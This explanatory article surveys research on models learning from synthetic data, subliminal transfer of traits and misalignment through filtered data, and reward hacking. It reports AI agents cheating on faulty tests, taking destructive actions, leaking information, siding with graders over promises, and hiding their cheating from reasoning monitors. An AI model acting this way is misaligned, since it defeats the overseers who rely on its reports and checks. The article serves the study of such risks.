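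The results of the eigenvalue experiment matched the theory fairly well. A new model trained on 10 million unchecked synthetic answers was worse than the model that had produced them, but accuracy nearly doubled with a perfect check.

The results for news summaries were more surprising. Feng and colleagues had Llama 2 write summaries, then used perplexity to select which ones to train the next model on. When Llama 2 made the selection, the next model was better than the original. When Llama 3 made it, the result was about the same as random selection, even though Llama 3 wrote better summaries. So a model can usefully check its own data, and a stronger model isn't necessarily a better checker.

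They attribute this to Llama 2 selecting examples that were easy to learn from. It also wrote summaries for many articles that had not been in its own training data, so new information still came in from outside. This doesn't contradict the result about constant self-checks, because this self-check distinguished between examples.

These experiments covered one round of training, but the checker's errors matter more over many rounds. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) analyses a regression model that repeatedly trains on its own output after a checker has removed implausible records. Although the checker only accepts or rejects each record, its decisions together move the model towards the checker's assumptions. If those assumptions are slightly wrong, the model improves at first and then levels off or gets worse. A stricter checker changes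 how fast this happens but not where the model ends up.

A well-informed checker can still help a lot. Yi and colleagues trained an image generator on only 500 handwritten digits, then retrained it 40 times on its own checked output. Its digits looked about as good as those from a model trained on 60,000 real images. Without the check, the same loop produced badly degraded digits.

*Self-Improving AI Agents through Self-Play* (Chojecki, 2025) similarly concludes that developers should improve the checker first, because in this theory self-correction typically stalls when checking is as error-prone as generating. The paper's mathematics gives a condition that is enough for improvement, but doesn't prove that a loop must fail without it.

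### Learning from self-made problems

Some models have improved by training on problems they made up, with a program or a proof checker checking the answers. In *The Frontier Must Grow* (Schröder, 2026), a 4-billion-parameter model wrote programs in the language Lua and predicted each program's output four times. If any prediction was wrong, the program went into the training data with the output it produced when run. After three rounds, the model's accuracy on a new exam of 2,340 programs had risen from 8.3 to 16.7 percent.

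In this setup, the model chose the questions but didn't influence the answers. It's less clear that repeating the loop helped. A model trained once on the same number of programs, all written by the original model, reached 14.6 percent, and the difference was inconclusive. Schröder also found no improvement on tasks in larger software projects, or when a 27-billion-parameter agent used the same loop.

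*Survive or Collapse* (Pu, Weng and colleagues, 2026) separated the check on the data from the reward for the answers. One part of the system wrote Python programs, and another predicted their output. The data check accepted a program only if it ran and gave the same output twice. The reward depended either on the real output or on how many of the model's 16 answers agreed.

With the data check, accuracy rose from about 14 percent to 71 percent when the rewards used the real output, and to 67 percent when the model was rewarded only for agreeing with itself. Without the data check, accuracy fell below 1 percent even when the rewards used the real output, because the training data filled up with programs that had no single right answer. A self-check was good enough as a reward as long as an external check decided which problems the model trained on.

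The results differed in a simpler language where every program has exactly one output, which already rules out ambiguous problems. Without the data check, models rewarded for the real output stayed near their starting accuracy, while those rewarded for agreement got worse.

The damage from a leaky check was hard to see at first. When Pu and colleagues rewarded the model for agreement and let through 5 percent of the programs that the check should have rejected, the gap between that reward and the model's true accuracy late in training was 0.44, compared with 0.16 without a leak. But accuracy on a separate test of the same task didn't collapse until they let through 40 percent, and the average over several tests held up until the leak was even larger.

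Mathematics has a particularly strict external check, because a computer can verify every step of a proof written in the programming language Lean. In *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026) started with a 7-billion-parameter model and 3,323 problems written in Lean. For each problem still unsolved, one copy of the model made up a related but easier one, and another copy tried to prove both. After 200 rounds, the small model had solved more of the original problems than a 671-billion-parameter model solved with four attempts at each.

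That comparison isn't quite fair, because the small model had made about 1,600 attempts at each problem by then and had trained on its successes. A better comparison is with ordinary reinforcement learning on the same problems. According to curves fitted to the results, the model would eventually solve about 7 percent more of them with self-made problems added to its training.

### What does an external check leave open?

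An external check ensures that the accepted data has the property it tests. Other properties can get worse without causing a single rejection.

| Check | What it secures | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Compiling a program | The text is valid code | Whether the program solves the task |
| Unit tests | The output is right for the tested inputs | Other inputs, security and readability |
| Running a program to get its output | The recorded output is correct | Whether the program is worth learning from |
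| Proof checker | The proof is valid for the formal statement | Whether the statement is useful or means what its author intended |

This helps explain why the compile check didn't prevent a decline while running Lua programs led to an improvement. HumanEval+ and MBPP+ measure whether a program solves a problem, and compiling the program doesn't test that. The questions in Schröder's exam were about what a program prints, and the training data contained that information.

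Bailey and colleagues also ran into the limits of the proof checker. They had to remove problems that were impossible to prove because of errors in translating them into Lean. The model-written problems also got worse over time. The model that wrote them earned a reward for problems that were hard but solvable, and it learned to produce long, convoluted statements. Eventually more than 80 percent had conclusions of the form "A or B", although every accepted proof was valid.

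To prevent this, the researchers used an unchanging copy of the original model to score whether each problem was relevant and clearly written. During a long trial run, they read generated problems and based the scorer's instructions on the flaws they found. The scorer is close to a self-check because it comes from the same model. Its standards can't drift as the other copies train, but it can still have the original model's blind spots.

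Chen and Li (2026), in *A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms*, show that the number of proved theorems can grow exponentially if theorems are well enough connected and new problems come from wandering between related ones. They also propose a method that favours a more diverse set of problems, to address the drift towards artificial complexity.

The reweighting formula gives a rough idea of how long a flaw will last under a fixed check. Suppose 30 percent of a model's programs contain a flaw, and each new model copies its training data exactly. If the check accepts flawed programs a tenth as often as sound ones, the share of flawed programs falls to about 4 percent after one round and 0.4 percent after two. If the flaw is a security hole that none of the tests cover, the check accepts both kinds equally often and the share stays at 30 percent. If the insecure programs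 are also simpler and pass the tests 90 percent of the time, versus 80 percent for secure ones, their share rises to about 44 percent after five rounds.

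## Can a harmful trait pass through data that looks clean?

A check on training data can only catch harmful traits that are visible in it. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) found in *Subliminal Learning* that a language model can pass on a preference, or a tendency to give harmful answers, through data in which neither people nor programs could reliably detect the trait.

### Owls in lists of numbers

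Their main experiment has five steps:

1. The researchers give a model a trait, for example by telling it in its system prompt (the standing instructions it reads before a conversation) that it loves owls. This model is the teacher.
2. The teacher continues lists of numbers such as "285, 574, 384".
3. A program throws out every continuation that breaks a strict number format, so no words remain.
4. The researchers fine-tune a fresh copy of the original model on the remaining lists. This copy, the student, never sees the instruction about owls.
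5. They ask the student about its favourite animal.

The student named the teacher's favourite animal or tree more than 60 percent of the time, according to *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026), Nature Asia's press release on the version of the study that *Nature* published in April 2026. A student whose teacher had no favourite named the same animal or tree 12 percent of the time. This control matters because training on number lists alone could change how a model answers questions about animals.

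The same thing happened with misaligned teachers, which tend to give harmful answers or otherwise act against their developers' intentions. Students trained on their number lists gave harmful answers even after the researchers removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666. In another version, a misaligned teacher wrote out its reasoning on maths problems, and the researchers kept only examples with correct answers and harmless-looking reasoning. The student still became misaligned, while students of aligned teachers did not. Traits also passed from teacher to student through computer code.

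Cloud and colleagues then looked for the traits in the data, but no method detected them reliably. They read many examples themselves, asked language models to classify them, and placed examples in a model's prompt to see whether it could pick up the trait.

The trait usually passed only between models with the same base model. Numbers from a teacher based on GPT-4.1 nano affected students based on GPT-4.1 nano, but not students based on Qwen2.5. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o did affect each other, probably because OpenAI had trained both from the same earlier copy. The 2025 summary of the study says the effect occurs "only" with a shared base model, while the account of the *Nature* version says "mainly", which fits later results better. That account also notes that favourite animals are very simple traits, and that more research is needed on how complex ones pass on.

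### Why imitation can carry a trait along

Cloud and colleagues also proved that if a student starts from the same parameters as its teacher, a single small enough training step towards imitating the teacher's output on any input moves the student towards the teacher in general.

A model with only two parameters, *a* and *b*, shows how a trait can pass through data that looks clean. Suppose the model's liking for owls is 2*a* + *b*, and the number it writes is *a* + 2*b*. Training the teacher to like owls raises *a* by 2 and *b* by 1, since *a* has more influence on the liking. This raises the teacher's liking for owls by 5 and its number by 4. A student with the same starting parameters then learns only to write the teacher's number. Its training changes *b* twice as much as *a*, since *b* has more influence on the number. The student matches the teacher's number once *a* has risen by 0.8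 and *b* by 1.6. These changes also raise its liking for owls by 3.2, almost two thirds of the teacher's increase.

In another model, the liking for owls might equal 2*a* − *b*. The same training on numbers would leave it unchanged, which is why the shared starting point matters.

Madl (2026), in *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning*, gives the algebra for networks of any size. Let Δ be the change in parameters that gave the teacher its trait, and let *J* be the matrix that describes how much each output changes with each parameter. If the student minimises the squared difference between its outputs and the teacher's, its first step points approximately in the direction *F*Δ, where *F* is the average of *J*ᵀ*J* over the training inputs. The overlap between this step and the teacher's change is

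Δ · *F*Δ = average of ‖*J*Δ‖² ≥ 0.

A squared length can't be negative, so the student doesn't move away from the teacher, whatever the inputs are. If the teacher acquired its trait through one small step that reduced some loss, the student's step reduces the same loss or leaves it unchanged. The overlap between the two steps is zero only when the teacher's step doesn't change the outputs that the student imitates.

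The theorem shows which direction the student moves, but not how far, and it covers only one small training step, while real training takes thousands. It also doesn't strictly apply to the owl experiment, because the teacher there had the same parameters as the student and differed only in being given an extra instruction.

Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) found in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* that an instruction such as "You love cats" acts much like a steering vector, a fixed amount added to a model's activations to change its behaviour. Activations are the internal values a model computes while processing a text. They also found that the student learns a similar vector from the numbers the teacher generated. Undoing the student's shift in that direction removed more than half of the trait's effect on its answers. For four animals, the vector had no effect on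 the original model's stated preferences, and the preference did not pass to students either.

### Is it an artefact of cheap fine-tuning?

In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (June 2026), Nief, Fu and colleagues argued that the effect depends on a particular training method, low-rank adaptation (LoRA). LoRA fine-tunes a model with little compute. It leaves the original parameters unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones, and a setting called the rank determines how many.

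With Qwen2.5-7B as teacher and student, the effect was strongest at middle ranks. A preference for cats passed best at rank 8 and a preference for eagles at rank 64. Neither passed when the researchers trained all the model's parameters. A student trained with Qwen's default system prompt mentioned wolves in 50.4 percent of answers when tested with the same prompt, but in 12.9 percent when tested without one. Nief and colleagues therefore call subliminal learning an unstable way to pass on behaviour. They could not check OpenAI's models, where the effect has been strongest, because the company doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works.

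A reply on the forum LessWrong, *Subliminal learning happens at every rank*, attributes the pattern to the learning rate, which controls the size of each training step, and the amount of data. Nief and colleagues had used the same learning rate at every rank. With the best learning rate for each rank, low ranks also passed on the trait. High ranks and full fine-tuning needed more data. Neither passed on the trait with 10,000 number lists, but full fine-tuning approached the LoRA results as the dataset grew to a million lists. Repeating the same 10,000 lists up to 40 times helped less than adding new ones.

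Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, also found transfer under full fine-tuning, in a much smaller model. So LoRA isn't necessary for transfer, and the June paper's title is too strong. That paper's finding about system prompts still stands, so a test of the student with the wrong prompt could miss the trait.

### Weaker transfer between different models

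Tang and colleagues also tested how much a teacher and student must have in common for a trait to pass between them. They used Pythia and OLMo, two families of small open models that come in versions with different starting parameters or training data. For each pairing, they tried many training settings and counted the students that were more likely to name the target animal than any control student was. The table shows how common these students were and how much their probability of naming the animal typically rose.

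| Teacher and student | Share of runs above every control | Median rise in those runs |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting parameters, training data in a different order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting parameters and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different sizes of Pythia | 18% | 1.9 points |
| Pythia and OLMo | 14% | 2.5 points |

In the last row, 774 students beat every control, while chance would rarely produce more than 229. But transfer between unrelated models was usually tiny, and these medians leave out the runs that failed. Choosing a teacher from another model family therefore greatly reduces the risk from number lists but doesn't remove it.

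Ordinary prose may carry more of a trait between model families than numbers do, because it can express an attitude in ways that any model can interpret. *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (Dixit, 2026) cites work by Draganov and colleagues in which a teacher model's attitude toward a subject passed to student models from other families through a standard set of instructions and answers. Neither filtering for meaning nor paraphrasing the whole dataset stopped the transfer.

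### Filtered records of agents at work

Companies also train agents on records of other agents' work. In *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*, Dang, Xie and Younis (2026) trained a teacher agent to delete things, using 150 tasks where deletion was the right response. The teacher then wrote 400 plans for safe tasks, such as reading files and writing reports. The researchers filtered out every plan that named a destructive tool or contained a word like "delete", "purge" or "wipe". They then trained a student agent on the remaining plans.

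The test had 100 ambiguous tasks, such as handling a suspicious file, where the agent could delete something or choose a reversible action such as archiving it. The student chose a destructive action first in 35.5 percent of trials, compared with 1.2 percent for the original model. Some of this increase came from learning to act at once instead of investigating. A control student, whose teacher had learned the same tasks with reversible tools, chose a destructive action in 6.9 percent of trials.

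In a simulated environment where agents could look around before acting and their actions took effect, the student irreversibly destroyed something in 33.9 percent of its attempts, compared with 11.2 percent for the control student and 6.4 percent for the original model. The student mostly obeyed when a task explicitly forbade destruction.

Individual students varied widely around these averages. Three students whose training differed only in the random seed chose destruction first in 59.8, 8.8 and 37.8 percent of trials. When the teacher was a Llama model and the student a Qwen model, the average rose from 16.2 to 25.5 percent, but one of the three students ended well below the original model. This is only modest evidence that the trait transfers between model families.

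Dang and colleagues also had a language model check the filtered plans for any hint of destruction. The model had caught all five destructive test cases that the word filter couldn't catch. It removed one of the 1,200 plans, and the students trained on the rest were no safer.

Dixit's experiment also used models from different families. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote about 1,000 records in which agents sometimes did harmful things, such as shutting down another agent's program. Gemini then removed the harmful steps, and Dixit trained Llama 3.3 70B on each version. Dixit tested the model in a fictional office scenario where it could leak confidential information.

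| Training records | Leaked information |
|---|---|
| None (original model) | 4.6% |
| Harmful steps left in | 24.9% |
| Harmful steps removed | 24.6% |
| Written as harmless from the start | 15.5% |

Removing the harmful steps made no measurable difference. Records that had been harmless from the start produced about half of the increase, so only the remaining 9 points or so can come from the harmful intent behind the original records. It's unclear how hidden that part was, because deleting steps can leave odd gaps or unnecessary preparations that a careful reader might notice. Dixit used a single test prompt for the scenario, so the exact figures are less reliable.

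### When the student writes and the teacher corrects

In on-policy distillation, the student writes the training text. The teacher only calculates how likely it would have been to write each token, and training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, tested whether misalignment can spread this way. They fine-tuned teachers on harmful responses in one narrow area, such as medical advice. Each student started as a copy of its teacher from before the fine-tuning.

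In one version, Gemini 2.5 Flash checked each of the student's answers before training and removed any that were misaligned or incoherent, which left 80 to 85 percent of them. The table shows how often the models gave coherent but misaligned answers.

| Model | Teacher | Student, with filter | Student, without filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 52.1% | 39.6% | 39.3% |
| Qwen3-14B | 49.8% | 37.6% | 36.8% |
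| OLMo-3-7B | 46.5% | 33.8% | 34.4% |

The filter failed because it checked the student's text, while the harmful influence was in the teacher's probabilities. Suppose the student writes that a patient with chest pain should see a doctor. The sentence is harmless and passes the filter. But a misaligned teacher may assign those words a low probability, and training then makes the student less likely to write them again.

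Training on harmful text could even make a model safer. In one experiment, Askin and colleagues took a misaligned Llama model and trained it again on 800 of the harmful examples that had misaligned it, this time using an aligned teacher's probabilities for every possible next token. The share of misaligned answers fell from 75.3 to 3.3 percent, the opposite of what someone would have predicted from reading the training text alone.

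Traits pass most easily when the teacher and student models are closely related. Some of Nemotron 3 Ultra's teachers were closely related to their student, but there is no sign that anything harmful spread. Even a model that only scores a student's answers can pass on a slight preference, which Kim and Choi found in 17 of 48 experiments in *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026).

The subject of the training text affected how much misalignment passed to the students. In another of Askin and colleagues' experiments, the original Llama model gave misaligned answers 6.7 percent of the time, and its misaligned teachers did so 83.3 percent of the time. The rate was 57.6 percent for students trained on the teachers' filtered answers to general questions and 25.6 percent for those trained on filtered answers to maths problems.

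With general questions, the student kept about two thirds of the teacher's increase in misaligned answers over the original model. If each later student kept two thirds of its own teacher's increase, the fifth student would still give misaligned answers about 17 percent of the time. With maths problems, the student kept about a quarter, and at that rate the third student would be within about 1 percentage point of the original model. These estimates are rough, because nobody has run this loop for five generations and a weak trait might fade faster than a strong one.

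### A signal that no single record contains

Tang and colleagues tested whether the frequency of numbers alone can carry a preference. They counted how often each number came first in 10,000 lists by a biased teacher. Then they took lists from the unbiased model and replaced every number with one drawn at random according to those frequencies. Pythia students trained on these lists showed 40 to 92 percent of the original effect, and OLMo students showed 5 to 36 percent. In earlier experiments with larger chat models, similar changes removed most of the effect, so frequencies are probably only part of the signal in those models.

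No reviewer could find such a signal by reading one list at a time. Suppose the original model starts 1 percent of its lists with 87, and the owl-loving teacher starts 1.2 percent with it. A list that starts with 87 is normal from either model. In 10,000 lists, the teacher would put 87 first about 120 times instead of 100, and chance alone typically moves the count by about 10. A reviewer would have to count all the lists, know the normal frequency, and know to look at 87 rather than at the many other numbers whose counts are off by as much through chance.

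In the formula for visibility, *d* is then practically zero, so human review of individual records would not remove this harm, even with many more reviewers. More skilled reviewers would not help much either, because *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) presents evidence that the signal comes from patterns in the teacher's parameters that have no meaning.

In *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning*, Schrodi, Kempf and colleagues trace some of the signal to "divergence tokens", the roughly 5 to 18 percent of tokens where teachers with different traits would have written something different. But identifying these tokens requires running the other teachers.

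A filter can also add a signal to the data. Dang and colleagues' word filter removed 39 to 84 percent of the biased teacher's plans, leaving none for some tasks. The mix of remaining tasks could therefore reflect the teacher's bias even if every remaining plan was harmless. That mix can't be the whole explanation, because the trait also passed between larger models when the filter kept most of the plans.

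Programs that compare whole datasets are better at finding differences, but not necessarily the harmful ones. A simple word-counting program could perfectly distinguish the biased teacher's plans from the original model's, but it did so by style, since the teacher wrote about 9 to 14 words per plan and the original model about 65. The control teachers wrote in the same terse style, but their students stayed close to the original model in the simulated environment.

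### What could reveal the trait?

Testing the student's behaviour is the most direct method, and it worked in all these experiments because the researchers knew what to look for. Dang and colleagues recommend testing both teacher and student on ambiguous tasks, where a changed default shows most clearly. General safety tests may not be specific enough. In Dixit's study, safety scores worsened by similar amounts for all the fine-tuned models, including those that leaked much less.

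A test can also miss a trait if it is run too early or measures the wrong thing. In one run described in the LessWrong reply, the student almost never answered "cat" for the first thousand training steps, even though the probability it gave to the word was rising steadily. Measuring that probability would have revealed the trait sooner. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that students often pick up related traits as well, so a test for the teacher's exact preference may miss part of the change.

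Researchers can also inspect the student's internals. Blank and colleagues saw the student's activations shift towards the teacher's steering vector during training, while a student trained on ordinary numbers showed almost no such shift. But they already had the vector to compare with. A developer who doesn't suspect a particular trait can compare the student's activations before and after training, but then has to work out which changes matter.

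How well these methods work depends on the trait. Madl found that a preference for a single name is fairly easy to detect after training, because the student gives that name an unusually high probability. Sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with users even when they are wrong, was much harder to detect. After Madl removed words that indicate agreement or correction from the training signal, students still acquired about 63 percent of the teacher's sycophancy, and none of the four audits Madl tried detected it.

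Dang and colleagues therefore recommend keeping track of where training data comes from, as does Madl. With a record of which model wrote a dataset, developers can identify which teachers to test and whether a teacher shares a base model with the student. If a teacher later turns out to be misaligned, they can also find the other models that need testing. The record can't show whether the data carries a trait. Developers can keep such records for data they generate themselves, but they usually have no record of which model wrote the text they collect by accident, such as the OpenAI answers on web pages in DeepSeek-V3's training data.

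## What happens when agents learn from their own actions?

A model can also acquire a harmful trait without a teacher, by trying things and training on whatever scores well. In reinforcement learning, the model trains on its own behaviour, an automatic score determines which attempts are reinforced, and the updated model makes the next attempts. The company Reflection trained its open model Beam this way. Beam made more than 100 million attempts in four weeks (*Beam Model Technical Report*, 2026), and people can read only a tiny fraction of them.

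The score is an imperfect measure of what the designers want, which makes reward hacking possible. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes a well-known early case, in which an agent playing a boat-racing game went in circles collecting points instead of finishing the race. Beam's developers found that when only a program checked whether answers met a user's formatting rules, the model learned to satisfy the program without really doing the task.

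### How a rare shortcut spreads

Suppose a model uses a shortcut in 1 percent of its attempts at some programming tasks. Honest attempts pass the automatic check half the time, so they score 0.5 on average, while the shortcut always passes and scores 1. If each round of training reweights the attempts in proportion to their scores, then

new odds of the shortcut = old odds × (score of the shortcut / score of honest work).

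The odds start at 1 to 99 and double every round. If honest work scored 0.9 instead, the odds would grow by only 11 percent per round.

| Round | Share of shortcuts if honest work scores 0.5 | Share if honest work scores 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1% |
| 5 | 24% | 1.7% |
| 10 | 91% | 2.8% |
| 20 | Over 99.9% | 7.7% |
| 50 | Over 99.9% | 66% |

Shortcuts therefore spread fastest on tasks that the model can't yet do honestly. If a faulty test makes a task impossible to do honestly, honest work scores nothing, and only shortcuts remain after a single round.

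Making a shortcut rarer at the start doesn't help much. A shortcut that begins in 1 in 10,000 attempts reaches half of all attempts after about 13 rounds, compared with about 7 if it begins in 1 in 100. But the score can't favour something the model never tries. For this reason, *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* argues that developers should pay attention to what a model explores as well as what they reward.

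Real training doesn't follow this formula exactly. In a simple version of the usual method, the push on the odds is proportional to *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the current share of shortcuts. The push is about 25 times weaker at 1 percent than at 50 percent, so a rare shortcut spreads slowly at first and then speeds up. *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics*, a follow-up to two posts by the research group Geodesic, examines these rich-get-richer dynamics and how much the outcome depends on the model's starting point.

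### From shortcuts to pleasing the grader

In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic published evidence that when a model learns a shortcut for one kind of task, the effects extend beyond that task. Discussing this work in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) write that training on open reward hacking made models misbehave more on prompts unlike those in training. They attribute this to the models coming to treat approval from the grader, the automatic process that scores their output, as a goal separate from doing the task.

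One remedy from that line of work is inoculation prompting, in which developers tell the model during training that the shortcut is allowed, so it isn't rewarded for disobeying. According to Højmark and colleagues, this partly prevents the wider misbehaviour, but the model can still generalise in undesirable ways.

Højmark and colleagues call a model reward-seeking to the extent that its behaviour depends on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. Meinke (2026), one of the study's authors, distinguishes this from reward hacking in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*. The boat in the racing game hacked its reward without any concept of a grader. Conversely, a model might see that it could cheat but do the work properly because it expects a grader to catch it. That model is reward-seeking, even though it does what the designers wanted.

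Reward-seeking is hard to measure because a model that follows the grader and one that follows its developers act identically whenever the grader and the developers agree. To tell the two apart, Højmark and colleagues, who work at OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research, trained two copies of the same model on different sets of invented documents. One set described a grader that rewards finishing the task and an OpenAI leadership that prefers honesty. The other set reversed the two preferences. The researchers used training rather than a prompt to convey these preferences because a capable model might have recognised a prompt as a test.

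The researchers applied this method to versions of OpenAI's o3 from different points in a reinforcement learning run without safety training. In one test, the model had to choose between keeping a promise to a supervisor and breaking it to finish a programming task. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Version of o3 | Documents said the grader rewards finishing | Documents said the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
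|---|---|---|---|
| Early in the run | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in the run | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Each figure comes from about 300 trials, so chance would typically move it by only two or three percentage points. The right-hand condition best shows how the harm could be missed, because a developer who tested only models that believed the grader valued honesty would have seen broken promises fall from 24 to 9 percent and concluded that training had made the model more honest.

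The tendency to side with the grader also rose on average across 14 coding tests, though its strength varied between tests. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained the open model gpt-oss-120b to reward hack, and its average shift towards whatever the grader supposedly preferred rose from 33 to 86 percentage points. These results don't measure how the released version of o3 behaves, because the versions tested had no safety training.

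The effect also failed to appear in Olmo 3, an open model whose developers had published versions from before and after reinforcement learning. The LessWrong user vigji repeated the experiment on it in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (2026). This was one person's course project, and Olmo 3 may have had less reinforcement learning than o3. Still, the result is a reason to be cautious about Meinke's claim that models are now "pretty convergently" reward-seeking.

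There is a theoretical reason to expect reward-seeking from large and varied training runs. Suppose a developer runs 1,000 rounds of training. If all of them use one kind of task, a trick for that task can be reinforced 1,000 times. If they are spread evenly over 100 kinds of task, a trick that works for only one kind can be reinforced just ten times, but a habit of working out what the grader rewards can be reinforced in all 1,000 rounds. *Physics of RL* presents a mathematical toy model in which this habit comes to dominate if the training is varied enough, even if it starts out very rare.

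Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues, turns such arguments into a framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. The framework also predicts that, for a fixed amount of compute, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments. The researchers tested the framework on real models in several training setups.

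If this prediction is right, developers may not be able to remove reward-seeking the way they usually remove a narrow trick, by adding tasks on which it fails. A model that correctly guesses what each new grader rewards would score well on those tasks too.

### Memories and tools

An agent can learn from its actions even if nobody retrains the model. Many agents save notes on past tasks and read them before the next one, write tools they reuse, or revise the order of their steps. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) tested whether these changes make agents less safe.

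Researchers had a coding agent built on the Chinese model Qwen3-Coder-480B work through a set of software problems for three rounds and store the strategies it learned. The model's parameters stayed the same throughout. Before it had any stored strategies, the agent refused 99.4 percent of harmful programming requests and successfully carried out 0.6 percent. With access to the strategies, it refused 54.4 percent and successfully carried out 20.6 percent. It neither refused nor completed the remaining quarter.

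Memory can also produce something like reward hacking. A customer-service agent whose memory shows that refunds earned good ratings may start offering refunds that nobody requested. Shao and colleagues wrote 40 such cases, set in sales, customer service, medicine and finance. In more than 60 percent of them, leading models of the time, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, repeated what had worked before at the expense of the people they were supposed to serve. In one case, a user had been shot, and the agent offered reassurance and suggested deep breathing.

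The researchers wrote those memories by hand, so the 60 percent figure measures how models respond to a misleading memory, not how often agents create one themselves. The researchers saw similar results when they simulated whole conversations between agents and users, but on a smaller scale.

Flaws carried over from one task to the next when agents reused their tools. Agents wrote and reused tools with possible security holes in over 76 percent of cases, and they failed to reject malicious external tools nearly 93 percent of the time. A tool with a security hole may still do its job well, which gives the agent no reason to replace it.

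Shao and colleagues also tested models that had changed their own parameters by training on tasks they had made up. All became less safe. The researchers repeated one run, measuring safety every ten steps for 200 steps, and found that it declined gradually. Safety probably fell because the training score measured success at programming and didn't reward refusals. Someone who compared each version only with the one before could easily have missed the decline, but a comparison with the original model would have shown it.

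### Cheating that spreads between agents

Agents also learn from each other's work. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents, mostly based on six commercial models. The agents solved programming problems that each included a faulty test. An agent could pass the test only by breaking a rule in its instructions, which Vaid counted as cheating. An honest agent could submit correct code and fail the test, or report the fault.

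When agents worked alone, 7 percent cheated. In teams, each agent could open a record of the code its teammates had submitted in the previous round and see whether the system had accepted it. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94 percent cheated too, compared with 4 percent of those that saw only honest work. The cheating spread entirely through what the agents read, without any retraining.

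Some agents cheated without an example to copy. When single agents were told that code passing the visible tests is accepted, 30 of 68 cheated. Among team agents who weren't told this and had an empty record, 4 of 68 cheated.

Rejecting a cheat did not reliably stop other agents from cheating. An AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but of the 172 agents who then saw a cheat in the record, 59 (34 percent) cheated themselves. Vaid's conclusion that rejection offers little protection seems too strong, because 34 percent is far below 94 percent, although the two figures come from different experiments. But 34 percent is also far above the rate for agents working alone, probably because even a rejected cheat shows other agents a method that passes the test.

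To test how far cheating would spread, Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent saw the latest code of six neighbours, without labels, and one planted agent cheated in every round. The share of cheaters rose from 11 percent in the first round after the planted cheat to 30 percent three rounds later. Among agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44 percent cheated, compared with 2 percent of the others. Copying probably wasn't the only cause, because in another experiment 14 percent of agents cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail, while none did when shown an empty record.

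Seeing an accepted cheat had much less effect once the example was no longer in the agent's context. Agents who had seen one and then got a new problem in the same conversation cheated 70 percent of the time, compared with 32 percent for agents whose first record had been empty. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39 and 32 percent. In the networks, all 3,055 agents followed the rule on the second problem. Clearing an agent's context would therefore remove most of this harm, unless developers had already used the accepted work to train the next model.

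Not every model copied cheats. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. However, Vaid notes that Hu and colleagues found that an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.7, copied far more often than GPT-5.5 in a different setting, so good behaviour in one experiment doesn't guarantee it in another.

Warnings from honest agents also worked well if they came early. After one teammate had cheated, 61 of 80 agents cheated with no warning, 12 with one warning and 2 with two. But once the record showed the cheat as accepted, 82 percent of agents cheated despite a warning. In the networks, warnings kept the share of cheaters at 12 percent instead of 30 percent.

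### Does the cheating become harder to see?

A shortcut also becomes easier to find as it spreads. In the first numerical example, a reviewer who reads ten attempts and recognises every shortcut has about a 10 percent chance of finding one at the start and a 94 percent chance after five rounds. The cheats in Vaid's experiments were easy to recognise too, since the AI reviewer rejected nearly all of them.

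Training can change this if developers penalise the cheats they catch. Vaid describes a 2025 study by Baker and colleagues in which a monitor read the models' written reasoning and detected reward hacking. When the researchers made the monitor's verdict part of the reward, models under strong training pressure kept cheating but stopped revealing their intentions in the reasoning. Vaid also cites a 2026 study by Mitrani Hadida and colleagues in which models learned to conceal their cheating even when they were penalised only for their final actions, and the concealed cheating carried over to new tasks.

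Extending the numerical example shows how this could happen. Suppose 0.9 percent of attempts use an obvious shortcut and 0.1 percent a subtle one. A monitor catches 80 percent of the obvious shortcuts and 10 percent of the subtle ones, and every attempt it catches scores zero. The average score is then 0.2 for the obvious shortcut, 0.9 for the subtle one and 0.5 for honest work.

| Round | Attempts that cheat | Attempts the monitor flags | Chance of at least one flag in 100 attempts |
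|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 0.73% | 52% |
| 3 | 0.6% | 0.10% | 10% |
| 5 | 1.9% | 0.19% | 18% |
| 10 | 27% | 2.7% | 93% |

After three rounds, the penalty seems to be working, and there is less cheating. After five, there is almost twice as much cheating as at the start, but the monitor flags only about a quarter as many attempts as it did then. By round ten, the subtle shortcut is so common that the monitor flags many attempts, even though it still misses nine in ten cheats. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate how a penalty can make the remaining cheats harder to recognise. If the monitor caught none of the subtle shortcuts, the number of flags would never rise again.

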